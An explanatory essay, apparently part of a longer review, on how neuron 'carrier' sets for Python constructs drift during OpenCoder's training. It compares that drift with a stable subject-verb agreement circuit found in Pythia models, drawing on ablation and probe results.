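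Wilam had expected the carriers to settle and had written down a rule for detecting it. The original rule marked twelve constructs as settling, all at the same late checkpoint, but this was an artefact of comparing that checkpoint with a closer neighbour. He corrected the rule and tested it on data with artificial settling added. It detected 99% of abrupt cases but none of the gradual ones dated to 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens. The observed change does slow down, so some carriers may have been settling gradually when the record ended.

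The carriers might also stabilize in the final phase of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. OpenCoder's main run kept the learning rate constant. On a short branch where it fell, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly, but the training data changed at the same time, so Wilam can't attribute the slowing to the learning rate.

To test whether the old carriers still mattered at the end of training, Wilam removed the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens. Only 14% of them still carried the same construct, which is close to the 13% overlap typical of two different constructs. Removing the old carriers increased the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons (interval −0.01 to 0.42), compared with 0.40 nats for the current carriers. Wilam concludes that the old set can't be distinguished from a random one and that whichever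 neurons are currently carriers perform the function.

That holds for the median but not for every construct. For 4 of the 14 constructs with an old set, removing that set did more damage than removing any of the construct's 320 random sets. If old sets were no different from random ones and the constructs were independent, the probability of this would be about 1 in 10 million. So at least some old sets still contain neurons that matter, either for the construct or for the model in general.

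Of the neurons that drop out of a carrier set, 57% return at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set, but the complete set never returns. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which training keeps drawing a different sample. Of five possible causes, he thinks the best supported is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them.

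He also writes that the construct stays as readable as before, because linear probes remain almost perfect throughout. But each checkpoint needs its own probe, so the scores show only that some direction separates the prompts at each checkpoint. Applying the probe trained on the 84-billion-token checkpoint to the final model would test whether the direction stays the same.

### A syntactic circuit that shrinks

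Research on English has produced different findings about the neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", through the training of Pythia-1b and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end.

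The attention heads behind the behaviour changed after the models had learned it. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The neurons were much more stable. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons at the subject by their estimated effect on the verb and looked for the smallest group that controlled at least half of the preference. In Pythia-1b, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end.

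They finally reduced the circuit in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head. If $G$ is the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb, the circuit's *necessity* is the share of $G$ that disappears when its components take their average values:

$$\frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%.$$

They also copied the circuit's activations from a plural sentence into its singular counterpart, or the reverse. This moved the model's preference 83% of the way to its preference on the sentence the activations came from. The circuit worked similarly well on relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, which is a much stricter test than any applied to Wilam's sets.

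Wilam points out that a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect are a different kind of set from 7,373 chosen for their activity. He also cites a result closer to his own. Wang and colleagues studied facts in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo and found that the most important 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of training steps apart.

OpenCoder could contain stable neurons that the turnover figures don't reveal. Twenty neurons are less than 0.3% of a carrier set, so if all the others changed, the turnover figure would be almost the same whether or not those twenty stayed. Removing the old sets is more informative, because if a stable core was already among the carriers at 84 billion tokens, removing it at the end of training should still do damage. The four constructs whose old sets did more damage than every random set are therefore the natural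 place to look for a stable core.

### A list of neurons or a circuit

*What, Where, and How* calls a construct's neuron set its circuit. The later papers use the term "carriers" instead, and in *Calibrated concept profiles* Wilam describes the carrier set as "a measurement, not a claim that neurons are concepts". The newer wording is better because "the construct's circuit" misleadingly suggests one lasting mechanism. Because of drift, a list from another checkpoint would name mostly different neurons. Drift doesn't make the list wrong for a released model, whose weights no longer change, but someone who trains the model further can't assume that the old list still applies.

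A list of neurons also leaves out the connections between them, which can change even when the neurons stay the same. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that some neurons switched during training from sending their signal through a head in layer 15 to sending it through one in layer 13.

It is still unknown how far either ablation result extends beyond its own model. Wilam tested removal in only one of his four combinations of model and language, and expects DeepSeek to need a different design because it has no clear peak layer. He says the carrier result still needs to be replicated on a second model. Independent studies by Yin and colleagues and Yao and colleagues concern programming languages as a whole and English grammar, respectively, so they don't replicate either result for a Python construct.
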